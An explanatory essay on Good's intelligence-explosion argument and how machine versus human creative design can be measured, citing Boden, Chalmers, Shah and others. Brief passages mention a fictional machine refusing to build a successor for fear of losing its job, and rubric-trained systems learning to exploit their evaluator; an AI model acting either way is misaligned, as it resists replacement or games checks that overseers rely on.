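# Will machines that design better machines surpass humans in creative design?

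## The claim, its steps and its basic terms

Recursive improvement is a process in which a system's output makes the next version of the system better at producing further improvements. The idea that machines might improve this way and surpass humans goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who published its best-known form in 1965. Creative design means work that is both original and useful, such as an engine, a drug molecule or an algorithm. Designing machines is one branch of design, and a machine that surpassed people at it might go on to surpass them in other branches. The idea stayed theoretical for half a century, but *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), names four start-ups that work on it and adds that the large AI companies are starting to pursue it too.

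### Good's argument

Good had the core of it by 1959. A machine that is good enough, he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and people could then hand over all the problems of science and technology. The version that later writers quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up a few sentences, which break down like this:

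1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes every person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would need to invent nothing further.

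Good said the last step holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but none of the five steps depends on the date.

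Step 4 needs more support than Good gave it, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied some in *The Singularity*. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than any that people can design. Since people designed it, it can design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers acknowledged that the argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He also allowed that a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban might stop capable systems from using their capacities.

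### Three links in the chain

The argument runs together three claims, and a reader could accept the first while rejecting the other two.

The first step is that machines come to design better machines. This requires a machine to produce a better design than its own designers could have, and to do the hard part of the work itself. People disagree about how much of the work counts as the hard part. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group on the subject at a meeting run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and the members soon found that they had to agree on what they meant. Under a loose definition, people may still carry out some steps as long as AI greatly speeds up the whole process, which in Conitzer's view already seems to happen. Under a stricter definition, people only supply hardware and approve proposed steps.

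Conitzer also ran a small test as an ordinary user, asking an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did this from a single prompt, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated a range of them. It had carried out the routine work of building a language model, but the model was still far weaker than the system itself.

The next step in the argument is that each gain makes the next one easier, or at least no harder. In Chalmers's example, a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. The first generation then takes two calendar years, the second takes one and the third takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the number of generations has no limit within four years, though Chalmers noted that physics would stop the series long before infinity.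 The example assumes that another 10 percent always takes the same two years of work. Ten such generations multiply ability by about 2.6. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, even an endless series ends only about 21 percent above its starting point. So designing ability has to grow at least as fast as the difficulty of the next improvement, and critics of Good doubt that it would. Conitzer allows that the process could fizzle out, yielding AI that is somewhat better but not of a new kind.

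Chalmers distinguished the doubling of speed in that example from the 10 percent gain in intelligence. A faster designer reaches the same designs sooner, while a more intelligent one may reach designs that the other would have missed.

The remaining claim is that the resulting ability includes creative design. This follows from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which covers every intellectual activity. It does not follow if the machine that starts the chain is less than ultraintelligent, such as a program that is superb at writing AI software and mediocre at everything else. Its skill at designing AI would then have to carry over to designing bridges, drugs and chairs, or produce new systems that can design them, and a person or machine would have to be able to tell the good designs from the bad.

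Good himself gave people "the advantage in imagination" and machines the advantage in speed and accuracy, but he thought the human advantage was smaller than it looks. Many chess ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master, and he believed much the same holds for other kinds of thought. The claim could also come only partly true, as in one of Conitzer's scenarios, where an AI proves theorems and breaks into computers far more easily than today's AI but hardly acts outside the digital world. Time may be another limit. In a post that Conitzer quotes, the AI company Anthropic observed that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

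### What makes a design creative

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both original and useful. Morris Stein gave an early version of this definition in 1953, and Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set it out in 2012 as the standard one. Dean Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, called the two-part definition by far the most common. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, give examples of products that meet only one condition. An airplane made of cinderblocks is original but useless, and a reinvented wheel is useful but unoriginal.

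The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden added surprise as a criterion, describing creative ideas in *Creativity in a Nutshell* as new, surprising and valuable. An idea may surprise us because it is unlikely, like an outsider winning a horse race, because it fits a familiar style in a way that nobody had noticed, or because it seemed impossible until someone had it. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) point out in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that most patent laws similarly require an invention to be useful, new and not obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field.

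"New" also has two senses. Boden calls an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to whoever has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives machine examples of both. A family of programs named BACON derived Ohm's law and Boyle's law from experimental data, which counts as P-creative because people had already discovered both laws. Another program designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that earned a patent in the 1980s, which counts as H-creative. A claim that machines surpass people requires H-creativity, because a program that rediscovers Ohm's law has only matched what a person already did.

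Boden's best-known distinction is between three kinds of creativity, and each has its counterpart in engineering:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Someone puts a camera into a mobile phone.
- Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted style or set of rules. Architectural programs have designed houses in the manner of Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses; each house is new, and every one obeys the rules of the style.
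- Transformational creativity changes or drops one of the rules, so that people can have ideas which the old rules excluded. Boden's example comes from the University of Sussex, where a team used an evolutionary program to develop oscillator circuits in real hardware. One circuit turned into a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor.

The radio depended on accidents, including a soldering iron that somebody had left plugged in. Boden took it as proof that transformation by machine can happen, but she doubted that anyone could aim for such a result with confidence.

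The boundary between exploration and transformation is debatable. In a comment on Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the computer scientist Alan Bundy drew a comparison with rugby. Players explore within the rules and the sport's governing board changes them, but the board is also exploring a larger space of possible rules. Bundy thought the hard part is constructing that larger space, which a human programmer has usually already done for the computer. Boden agreed that there is no clear-cut line but kept the distinction, because only transformation alters any of the starting rules.

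Some of Boden's judgments from 2009 are out of date. She held that combination is the hardest of the three for computers because they lack the general knowledge that any adult has, but today's AI systems learn from almost the entire web. Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that such systems combine and explore creatively but deny that they transform, arguing that a system that imitates human text stays within what humans have already thought. The two researchers infer this from how the systems work, and they describe testing for transformation as an open problem that may have no solution.

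All these definitions concern the product, while others concern the maker. Kim and Runco discuss a further criterion, intention, on which anything made purely by a machine scores zero. Adopting it would settle the question by definition. Boden set aside whether a computer can "really" be creative and asked whether its results could at least appear creative. Chalmers likewise measured intelligence by behavior alone. Since the question here is who designs better, we should compare the products.

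### What it would mean to surpass people

A machine might surpass the average person, the best living expert, or a team or community of experts, and it might do so on a single task or across design generally. People who report that a machine has outdone humans often don't say which of these they mean. The artist Harold Cohen said of AARON, the drawing program he wrote, "I am a first-class colorist. But AARON is a world-class colorist." If Cohen was right, the program had surpassed an expert in one part of art, the use of color.

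Chalmers distinguished three levels: AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. All three compare the machine with an individual human, as Good did. But large teams design modern AI systems, drawing on the published work of a whole field, so a machine could outdo any individual engineer and still be less capable than the community that built it. A machine has to match that community at designing AI to start Good's chain, and it has to match many such communities at many kinds of work to surpass humans in creative design as a whole.

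The opposite mistake is to ask too much of AI. Boden recalls that the AI researcher Seymour Papert warned against the "superhuman human fallacy", which is to declare that AI has failed because it cannot equal the greatest human minds, even though most people cannot equal them either.

### The design loop

Much of design, by people or machines, follows a cycle of proposing something, testing it, keeping the best and proposing again. Suppose an engineer wants to lighten a shelf bracket that weighs 400 grams and has to hold 50 kilograms. The engineer draws ten variants, some with a thinner arm and some with holes, loads each one in a test rig and rejects those that bend. The lightest one left weighs 370 grams, so the engineer draws ten variants of it and tests again. After enough rounds, the bracket may weigh half as much as the original, in a shape that nobody worked out beforehand. Thomas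 Edison's team developed the light bulb in much the same way, trying one filament material after another.

The evaluator is whatever scores the designs, here the test rig and a pair of scales. The loop can only improve what the evaluator measures. A bracket that holds the load but rusts through in a year would still win, because the rig doesn't test for rust.

Boden describes evolutionary programs that automate the cycle by making random changes to their own rules and breeding from the best results. In her account, producing variants is easier than evaluating them. People can often specify what they want in a new drug molecule clearly enough for a program to score the candidates. They cannot do this for pictures, so a person had to pick the favorites in every round of a system that Karl Sims built in 1991.

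Running the loop on brackets improves the brackets but not the loop itself. Recursive improvement begins when the loop works on its own parts. For instance, it might improve its method of drawing variants so that the next search takes five rounds instead of ten. The improvement continues only if the better method also helps to find a still better one.

Today a language model often proposes the designs in the loop. A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can write prose, code or the specification of a part. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it, and the result goes into the model's next input. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe agents that apply the bracket routine to software, testing and correcting their own code until it meets every requirement.

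### Which evidence bears on which link

Theory can partly answer whether machines can design better machines and whether the gains build on one another. Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves test both claims on a small scale, and AI laboratories' reports on how much of their own research is now done by machines test them on a large one. The step to creative design needs other evidence. Controlled comparisons of people and machines, on design tasks and on research ideas, can show who does better on average and against which kind of rival. Notable machine-made designs can show that machines have achieved historical novelty at least once, though a list of successes gives little evidence of how often the same systems fail. Work on training systems toward goals that nobody can write down is relevant to the evaluator, which the loop needs in order to run in fields such as art or architecture.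 Forecasts cover all three steps, but they record what people expect, and Good's own forecast was wrong.

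## How creativity, design quality and usefulness are measured

Finding out whether machines design better than people requires scoring the designs of both. Originality, usefulness and surprise are easy to define in words, but researchers measure them in very different ways, and the choice of method can determine whether people or machines score higher.

### Formulas for creativity

One approach is to give each criterion a number and combine the numbers. Yang and Tuzhilin (2026), in *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, do this for Boden's three criteria, which they call newness, value and surprise. Their formula is

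C = Nᵅ × Vᵝ × Sᵞ

where C is the creativity of an object, N its newness, V its value and S its surprise. The exponents α, β and γ are weights that vary from field to field.

Newness is the distance between the object and the most similar thing that already exists, so an exact copy scores zero. An average distance to everything that exists would give a copy a positive score. Value can come from experts' criteria or a market price. Surprise is either how improbable the object was, given what came before it, or how far it is from what an informed observer would have predicted. The formula covers historical creativity if the existing things include everything ever made, and psychological creativity if they include only what one person knows.

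Yang and Tuzhilin derive the formula from eight postulates. The most important one is that an object is creative only if its newness, value and surprise are all above zero. Their example is a keyboard with the letters in a new order. It's new, and it has value if somebody wants to use it, but everyone knows that letters can be rearranged, so it surprises nobody and its creativity is zero. This example is debatable, because if one arrangement doubled typing speed, people would be surprised by how well it worked, even though they knew letters could be rearranged.

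Three other postulates hold that each criterion can be present without the others. Random lines on paper make a new picture of no value, and a Van Gogh print has value without being new. A further postulate is that a small change in newness can produce a large change in surprise, as when changing one word creates all the surprise in a joke, and that a large change in newness can produce only a small change in surprise. *The Magnificent Seven* moves the story of *Seven Samurai* from feudal Japan to the American West, which changes a great deal on screen but surprises few people who know the original. The last three postulates require that all the scores have an upper limit, that creativity varies smoothly with its components, and that a copy has no newness.

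Franceschelli and Musolesi had earlier proposed adding the three components. Their measure, which they presented in *DeepCreativity* (2022) and tried out on nineteenth-century American poetry, is a weighted sum with equal weights by default. The two formulas can rank the same designs differently:

| | Newness | Value | Surprise | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless novelty | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0 |
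| Sound design | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

Adding scores for newness, surprise and value can rank a useless novelty, such as a cinderblock airplane, above a more useful design, because its newness and surprise make up for its lack of value. Multiplying the scores instead gives the airplane a total of zero, because its value is zero. This matches the standard definition of creativity, under which the airplane is not creative at all.

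Multiplication protects less against designs that are almost useless. With all exponents equal to 1, the novelty in the table needs a value of only 0.17 to tie with the sound design. Setting β to 2, which doubles the weight of value, raises this threshold to 0.32. So anyone who applies the formula to bridges or medicines has to choose the exponents carefully.

### Testing the formula on chess and paintings

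Simonton proposed multiplying the three criteria in 2012 but did not test the idea on data. Yang and Tuzhilin ran two tests. For chess, they used a database of 94,565 games from 1610 to 2024. A move counted as new if nobody had played it in the earlier games. They took its value from Stockfish, a strong chess program, and measured its surprise as its distance from the average of the moves earlier players had chosen in the same position. To identify creative moves, they collected experts' comments on the games and used three language models to pick out those that actually discussed creativity. This left 639 moves, 78 percent of them labeled creative.

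Yang and Tuzhilin reported the result as an AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen creative move scores higher than a randomly chosen uncreative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The plain formula reached 0.618, and a version that allowed each component to have a curved effect reached 0.636, both only a little better than guessing. The value component may partly explain these weak results. The researchers used Stockfish's score directly, and that score is positive when White is ahead and negative when Black is, so a strong move by Black lowers the value component.

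The second test used auction records for Western paintings and measured each painting's value by its highest price, adjusted for inflation. No expert comments were available, so three language models searched the web and wrote comments on the creativity of works by Käthe Kollwitz, Pierre-Auguste Renoir and Pablo Picasso. Another program turned the comments into scores between 0 and 1 for 1,862 paintings. The formula's predictions were off by about 0.03 on average. However, the language models had judged most of the paintings creative, so the scores were similar and even a crude prediction would have been close.

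Neither test compared multiplication with addition. Yang and Tuzhilin found no earlier method that they considered comparable, so they compared their chess result with an AUC of 0.60 from a study that predicted patients' responses to treatment. The postulates make a persuasive case for multiplying, but the data add very little support.

In *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) propose several separate measures because they doubt that one number can capture musical creativity. They also discuss an experiment by Salamanca and colleagues in which 43 listeners judged unfinished pieces. Value and novelty predicted how creative the listeners found a piece, and surprise added nothing to the prediction. Rossignol and colleagues suspect that listeners have trouble telling novelty from surprise, whereas a computer could separate them. A piece can be unlike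 any other music and still be predictable from one bar to the next. They have not yet tested their own measures against human judgments.

### Engineering measures

*Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness* (Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith, 2003) proposed four measures that design researchers still use: novelty, variety, quality and quantity. Novelty and quality apply to each idea, while variety and quantity apply to a set of ideas.

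Shah and colleagues illustrated their measure of novelty with a student contest to build a device that would travel as far as possible on a fixed supply of compressed air. They split each of the 46 entries into four features: thrust, medium of travel, type of motion and number of parts. A feature's score is the share of entries that did it differently, multiplied by 10. Only two devices traveled on water, so that choice scores (46 − 2) / 46 × 10, or about 9.6. Thirty-four traveled on the ground, which scores about 2.6. A device's novelty is the weighted average of its four feature scores.

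Three entries tied for the highest novelty score, 8.46. One was a catapult, which flew 200 feet and won easily, while the other two went only 8.42 and 3.92 feet. The novelty score doesn't reflect this difference, which is why Shah and colleagues insist on measuring quality too. The students' own novelty ratings agreed only moderately with the calculated scores, with a correlation of 0.62 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). They rated the catapult 5.43, the second-lowest of all 46 entries.

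Quality means how feasible an idea is and how closely it meets the specifications, as estimated before anyone builds it. The scores depend heavily on how the criteria are weighted. In one example, Shah and colleagues scored four designs for a mechanical link on lightness and ease of manufacture, and counted lightness double. The lightest design, which was also the hardest to make, scored highest, with 7.0 out of 10 against 5.7 for the easiest to make. With equal weights, the easiest to make would have won by 6.8 to 5.5.

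To measure variety, the researchers arrange a set of ideas in a tree. Ideas count as far apart if they rely on different physical principles and as close if they differ only in a dimension. One student's six designs for a golf ball collector all used some kind of shovel and scored 2.6, while another student's six used several different principles and scored 8.7. Nelson, Wilson and colleagues, in *Refined metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, later found flaws in this measure and proposed a replacement. *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity* points out that there is also no established way to compute the novelty of a whole set from the scores of its members.

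Shah and colleagues decided against merging the four measures into one because each measures something different and the total would be hard to interpret. Their novelty score measures how rare an idea is within the collection being studied, so a device can score highly in a class of 46 students and still be an old invention. Only a search of earlier work can establish that an idea is historically new.

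### Asking experts

Psychologists often measure creativity by asking people who know the field instead of using formulas. Teresa Amabile introduced this method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, in 1982. Several experts rate the same products without consulting one another, and a product counts as creative to the extent that they agree it is. The experts need no list of criteria. They may not even know why they find one product more creative than another, as Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*.

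*How Should We Measure Creativity in Design Studies?* (Miller, Hunter and colleagues, 2020) compared this method with Shah's on 932 ideas for a milk frother, all by engineering students. The two methods' quality scores agreed to some extent, with a correlation of 0.31. Their novelty scores had a correlation of −0.11, so ideas that the experts found more novel tended to score slightly lower on Shah's measure. A study of human and machine designs could therefore reach different conclusions about originality depending on which of these two standard methods it used.

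To find out why, the researchers had four raters arrange ten of the sketched ideas on a board by similarity while thinking aloud. The raters talked mostly about how a device frothed the milk and what it looked like, and very little about its power source. In Shah's tree, however, the power source counts most and appearance least. This mismatch is a plausible explanation, though the sample is small.

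Experts are expensive, so many studies use less qualified judges. Miller and colleagues compared experts' ratings with those of psychology students who had at least 20 hours of training. The students' ratings of novelty correlated with the experts' at 0.74, but their ratings of quality correlated at only 0.50, and they also agreed less with one another about quality. It seems easier to see that a design is unusual than whether it would work. Agreement also depends on the field. In earlier studies that Miller and colleagues cite, the correlation between experts and novices was 0.89 for short stories but 0.22 for poems.

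Expert ratings measure what informed people currently think of a design but can't establish whether they are right. This becomes a serious problem if machines overtake the experts. A design that no expert understands might get a low rating for that reason alone. It would not be creative under Amabile's definition until experts agreed that it was.

### Divergent-thinking tests

Some tests measure a person's ability to produce ideas rather than the quality of finished work. In the Alternate Uses task, the test-taker lists as many uses as possible for an ordinary object, such as a brick. The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking include similar exercises. Scorers count the ideas, a measure called fluency, and usually also assess how unusual the ideas are.

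Language models can take these tests, but their fluency scores mean little because they can list a thousand uses for a brick in a few minutes. The tests also leave out most of what a designer does. Shah and colleagues considered fluency and novelty inadequate for engineering because a design must also perform its function to the required standard. A high score shows that a person or machine can come up with unusual ideas on demand, but it doesn't show whether any of those ideas would work when tested.

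### Patents and human-competitive results

Patent law provides one measure of creativity. It requires an invention to be non-obvious, which is close to Boden's criterion of surprise and would exclude most keyboards that only rearrange the keys. Examiners search earlier inventions before applying this test, so a patent is better evidence of historical novelty than a high score from comparing an idea with others in a single group.

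But the comparison is with a person of ordinary skill, so an invention can pass the test without being beyond the best engineers. A patented device does not have to outperform existing ones, and many never sell. The test is also pass or fail, so it cannot rank two inventions that both pass.

The computer scientist John Koza wanted a standard for results from genetic programming, a technique that evolves computer programs by mutation and selection. Koza and colleagues drew up eight criteria and called a result "human-competitive" if it meets at least one:

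- It matches or improves on an invention that somebody has patented, or would qualify for a patent today.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new at the time.
- It equals or beats a result in an archive that a recognized panel of experts maintains.
- It deserves publication as a new scientific result, regardless of the fact that a machine produced it.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
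- It equals or beats a result that people regarded as an achievement when it first appeared.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
- It wins or holds its own in a regulated contest against people or programs that people wrote.

These criteria measure a result's value to the field rather than the program's apparent cleverness, so they are hard to satisfy with a toy problem. But a human-competitive result is not necessarily better than human work. A program that reinvents a circuit patented in the 1930s meets the first criterion, although in Boden's terms the circuit is only P-creative. The fourth criterion requires something new, and a result that beats the latest human solution under the fifth shows that a machine has surpassed people on that problem. A report that a machine's design is human-competitive is therefore much more informative if it names the criterion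 the design met.

### Distances and automatic judges

Counting features by hand takes too long for thousands of designs, so many researchers now use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text or image. Similar items should get similar lists, so researchers use the distance between two lists to measure how different the items are. *IDEAFix* (2026), for example, describes a test of language models in which an idea's novelty is its distance from a pool of common ideas. Nonsense is also far from common ideas, so the test separately checks whether each idea is coherent.

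Embedding distance can easily fail to distinguish superficial changes to a design from structural ones. Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Design Creativity Bench* by making superficial edits to web pages, such as new colors or wording, and structural ones, such as reordering or deleting elements. Two standard embeddings separated the two kinds of edit only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.64 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. All of the researchers work for Kombai, a company that sells AI tools for interface design.

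Rusia and colleagues then trained an extra layer on top of the embeddings to ignore the superficial edits, and compared pages section by section. The resulting score agreed well with human labels on 100 pairs of designs, with an AUC of 0.85. This is a reason to distrust any originality score that nobody has checked against human judgments, though raw embeddings may still be useful in some fields. Yang and Tuzhilin's newness scores for paintings came from standard embeddings without this extra training.

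A language model can also act as the judge. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared such judges' ratings of research ideas with human ratings. The correlation was 0.68 for novelty relative to a given set of papers, 0.50 for novelty relative to papers found by a web search, and 0.31 for quality. Like the psychology students, the automatic judges did better on novelty than on quality.

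Rusia and colleagues found a different weakness in models' ratings of how similar two designs are. The best model agreed with people more closely than any embedding method did, but when the researchers altered a page step by step, the model's similarity score did not always fall as the changes grew. They chose an embedding method for their benchmark because it passed this test.

### When value appears late

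A design may be worth far more, or less, than people think when it first appears. Van Gogh's paintings are the usual example, and Yang and Tuzhilin allow for such cases by scoring each work by the highest price it has ever fetched. But a work that sold for a fortune during a craze keeps its high score after the price collapses, and a painting from last year has had little time to reach its highest price.

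The delay makes it hard to compare people with machines. The best human designs have had decades or centuries to gain recognition, while nearly all designs by current AI systems are recent. If we compare the two on reputation, market price or influence, the machines start at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of their designs. A design may also attract early attention because a machine made it, which could favor the machines.

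Designs are easier to judge when a test can quickly show how good they are. Programmers can measure an algorithm's speed on the day they write it, but a drug takes years of trials, and a building may need a generation of use before anyone knows whether people like living in it. Clear verdicts on machine design should therefore come first in fields such as software and mathematics, even if machines turn out to be equally good at architecture.

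### One original design and a thousand similar ones

Suppose an AI system designs a chair unlike any in existing catalogs, and the design scores very highly for originality. If a thousand other customers then ask for a chair and each gets nearly the same one, every chair is still original compared with the catalogs, even though the system has produced only one idea.

Measures of single designs can't show how similar the designs are to each other, so researchers also need measures of whole sets, such as Shah's variety metric or the average distance between pairs. Rusia and colleagues measure how much a model's designs differ from those of other models, and how much they change when the same model gets a related task for a different kind of product. A high score on one measure didn't guarantee a high score on the other, and the model whose designs differed most from those of other models changed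 its designs the least between tasks.

Variety is easier to judge with an estimate of how much to expect. For one sample brief, a page on which a clinic manages staff permissions, Rusia and colleagues listed 51 structures that a competent designer could defend. They had a language model estimate how conventional each choice was, then calculated that two designers working independently would pick the same structure about 3 percent of the time. That figure depends entirely on the model's estimates, so real designers may pick the same structure more often.

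The formulas can account for homogeneity if researchers keep the collection of existing designs up to date. Once the first chair is in the collection, a second one like it scores almost nothing for newness. If the collection is never updated, a thousand similar chairs can each be scored as new. In their chess test, Yang and Tuzhilin added each year's games to the collection before they scored the next year's moves.

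Variety also affects quality. Shah and colleagues argue that a designer whose ideas are all alike is less likely to find a better idea of a different kind. In a design loop, an engineer who tests a hundred near-copies of a bracket learns little more than from testing one.

### Scoring what is easy to check

Usefulness often has parts that are easy to check and parts that are not. Rusia and colleagues score it with yes-or-no questions about each page, such as whether it shows the required information and has a button for every action. Each of the fifteen models they tested satisfied more than 90 percent of the items, which is good evidence that the pages contain what the client asked for. But two pages can pass every item and one can still be much more pleasant to use.

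Lists like this, called rubrics, are now common in the training of language models. Experts write the questions, a second model answers them for each output, and the first model is trained to raise its total score. Rossignol and colleagues object that a higher total may only mean that the output fits the checklist better on the surface. For example, it is easy to check whether a melody contains a note outside the expected scale, but a system can easily pass by adding a stray note. Training can make this worse because a system may learn to exploit its evaluator.

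*Creativity and Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey by Franceschelli and Musolesi, describes a measure that computes value as a weighted sum of performance variables. The method's main limitation, according to the survey, is that someone has to choose those variables. For an engine, they might be power, weight and fuel consumption. The choice is much less clear for a chair, where comfort matters as much as strength, or for a poem.

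Easy checks are still useful. A bridge that fails a load test is a bad bridge, whatever its other merits. But it is a mistake to treat a pass as proof of quality, especially when competing designs all pass and differ only in ways the test doesn't measure.

### Whether the process matters

All the measures so far assess what a designer produces. Many philosophers and psychologists think creativity also requires intention, understanding or a certain kind of thinking. On this view, a person who spills paint and happens to produce a beautiful pattern has not been creative.

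Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) distinguish two views of creativity. The functionalist view considers only whether the output is new, valuable and surprising. The ontological view also considers how the work came about, who made it and how the maker relates to a wider culture. They argue that AI agents are creative in the functionalist sense, though not at the highest level, but fall short in the ontological sense because they have no interest of their own in a task, do not keep learning from experience after training, and lack intentions and a personality. Franceschelli and Musolesi connect all three shortcomings to a lack of consciousness and conclude that intelligence may be enough to produce creative work but not to be creative.

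Some accounts of the creative process include machines. In *Measuring Creativity*, Moruzzi (2020) identifies three measurable features of every creative process (problem-solving, evaluation and naivety) and proposes using them to assess both natural and artificial systems. Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves note that agents which produce a result, evaluate it and try again closely match Amabile's description of how people create.

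A forecast about designs needs to consider only the designs, which answers the objection. If a machine produces better engines than any engineer, it has surpassed engineers at designing engines, even if it has no interest in the work. Franceschelli and Musolesi give a parallel from nature, which produces shells and leaves that we find new, valuable and surprising, without any agent creating them. Products are also easier to study than the design process. Shah and colleagues first tried to study the process by filming designers who thought aloud as they worked, but the mental steps were so hard to observe that they switched to scoring the results.

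The process still matters for deciding who deserves credit. Good's argument requires the machine to do the hard part, and judges cannot tell from a finished design whether a person framed the problem, suggested the approach or picked the best of many attempts. Franceschelli and Musolesi report that the creativity of a model's output depends strongly on the creativity of the prompt. A fair comparison therefore requires a record of what people contributed, including any selection before judging.

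## Arguments about whether a designer can be outdone and whether gains compound

Some writers have held that the credit for a machine's designs always belongs to the people who built it, because whatever comes out of the machine must trace back to them. If these writers are right, no machine can design a better machine than its makers could, and Good's chain of machines designing better machines never starts. Even if they are wrong, the chain may gradually stop, since each improvement could be harder to find than the one before.

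### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could still produce new results. People could make up a formula that nobody had studied and have the engine compute its values, and they might get numbers that they would never have thought of obtaining otherwise. But she denied that the engine could anticipate a mathematical truth. People would still have to decide which formulas were worth computing.

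The computing pioneer Alan Turing answered Lovelace a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the engine could have too, given the right program. Lovelace had seen no such program, but it doesn't follow that none can exist, so Turing's reply leaves the question open.

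Turing then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work did not come from what they had been taught or from following well-known principles. People's abilities also come from somewhere else, so that alone is not a reason to deny that machines can be original.

Another version of the argument is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. But Lovelace had written about originating, and the University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls Turing's switch to surprise peculiar. The criticism is fair, because a careless person is easy to surprise, and what matters in creative design is whether a machine can surprise someone who knows the field.

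Turing drew a better argument from the same experience. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Nobody does, so working out consequences can produce new knowledge even if people supplied every starting fact, as in a mathematical proof.

In his last reply to Lovelace, Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. Lovelace had said that what a machine can do depends on what people know how to order it to do. With a child machine, people would need to know only how to order it to learn, and the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. But this doesn't explain how the machine could become better than its teacher, since it could be hard to understand and still be worse at everything.

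### Ashby's selector

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found the study of control in animals and machines, took up the question in his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* He connected it with an old argument for the existence of God, which holds that a product can never contain more design than its maker put in. Ashby answered that a machine can outplay its designer if it uses information from its own experience. For example, a machine could try chess moves at random, keeping the habits that win games and dropping those that lose. Some of the random moves would be ones the designer never considered, and the results of the games would show which of them work.

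Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, worked out the method in more detail. He first claimed that new ideas are easy to produce. Take the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, written in a code of 73 binary symbols. If each collision that sends an air molecule left or right counts as one symbol, then by Ashby's calculation the molecules in a cubic centimeter of air produce this equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. They also produce every false variation of it. Ashby argued that a child who doodles equations becomes a mathematician by ceasing to write the false ones, and that we therefore admire geniuses for their ability to select.

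Ashby then answered the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it select. He compared a critic who says this to a medieval engineer who knew levers and pulleys and would have concluded that no machine could multiply a person's power. A stoker can keep a whole factory running by shoveling coal, because a small effort releases much more energy. Selection can also work in two stages. Ashby imagined choosing between the only two plumbers he knew, a choice of one bit, which is the amount of information in a choice between two equal options. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits, and so does far more selecting than Ashby did.

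Ashby had also built a machine that worked this way, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle, and it came to rest only when all four needles were stable at the center. If somebody disturbed the settings, the machine drew new ones from a table of random numbers until the needles settled again. The table held about 300,000 combinations. Ashby had not worked out in advance which would succeed, so in this limited sense the machine found answers that its designer did not have.

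The argument from random variation and selection shows that a machine could outdo its designer eventually, but not that it could do so in a practical amount of time. Ashby acknowledged that the number of combinations to try can grow exponentially with the number of parts in a design. Twenty parts with ten options each give 10²⁰ combinations, and a machine that checked a million a second would need about three million years to try them all.

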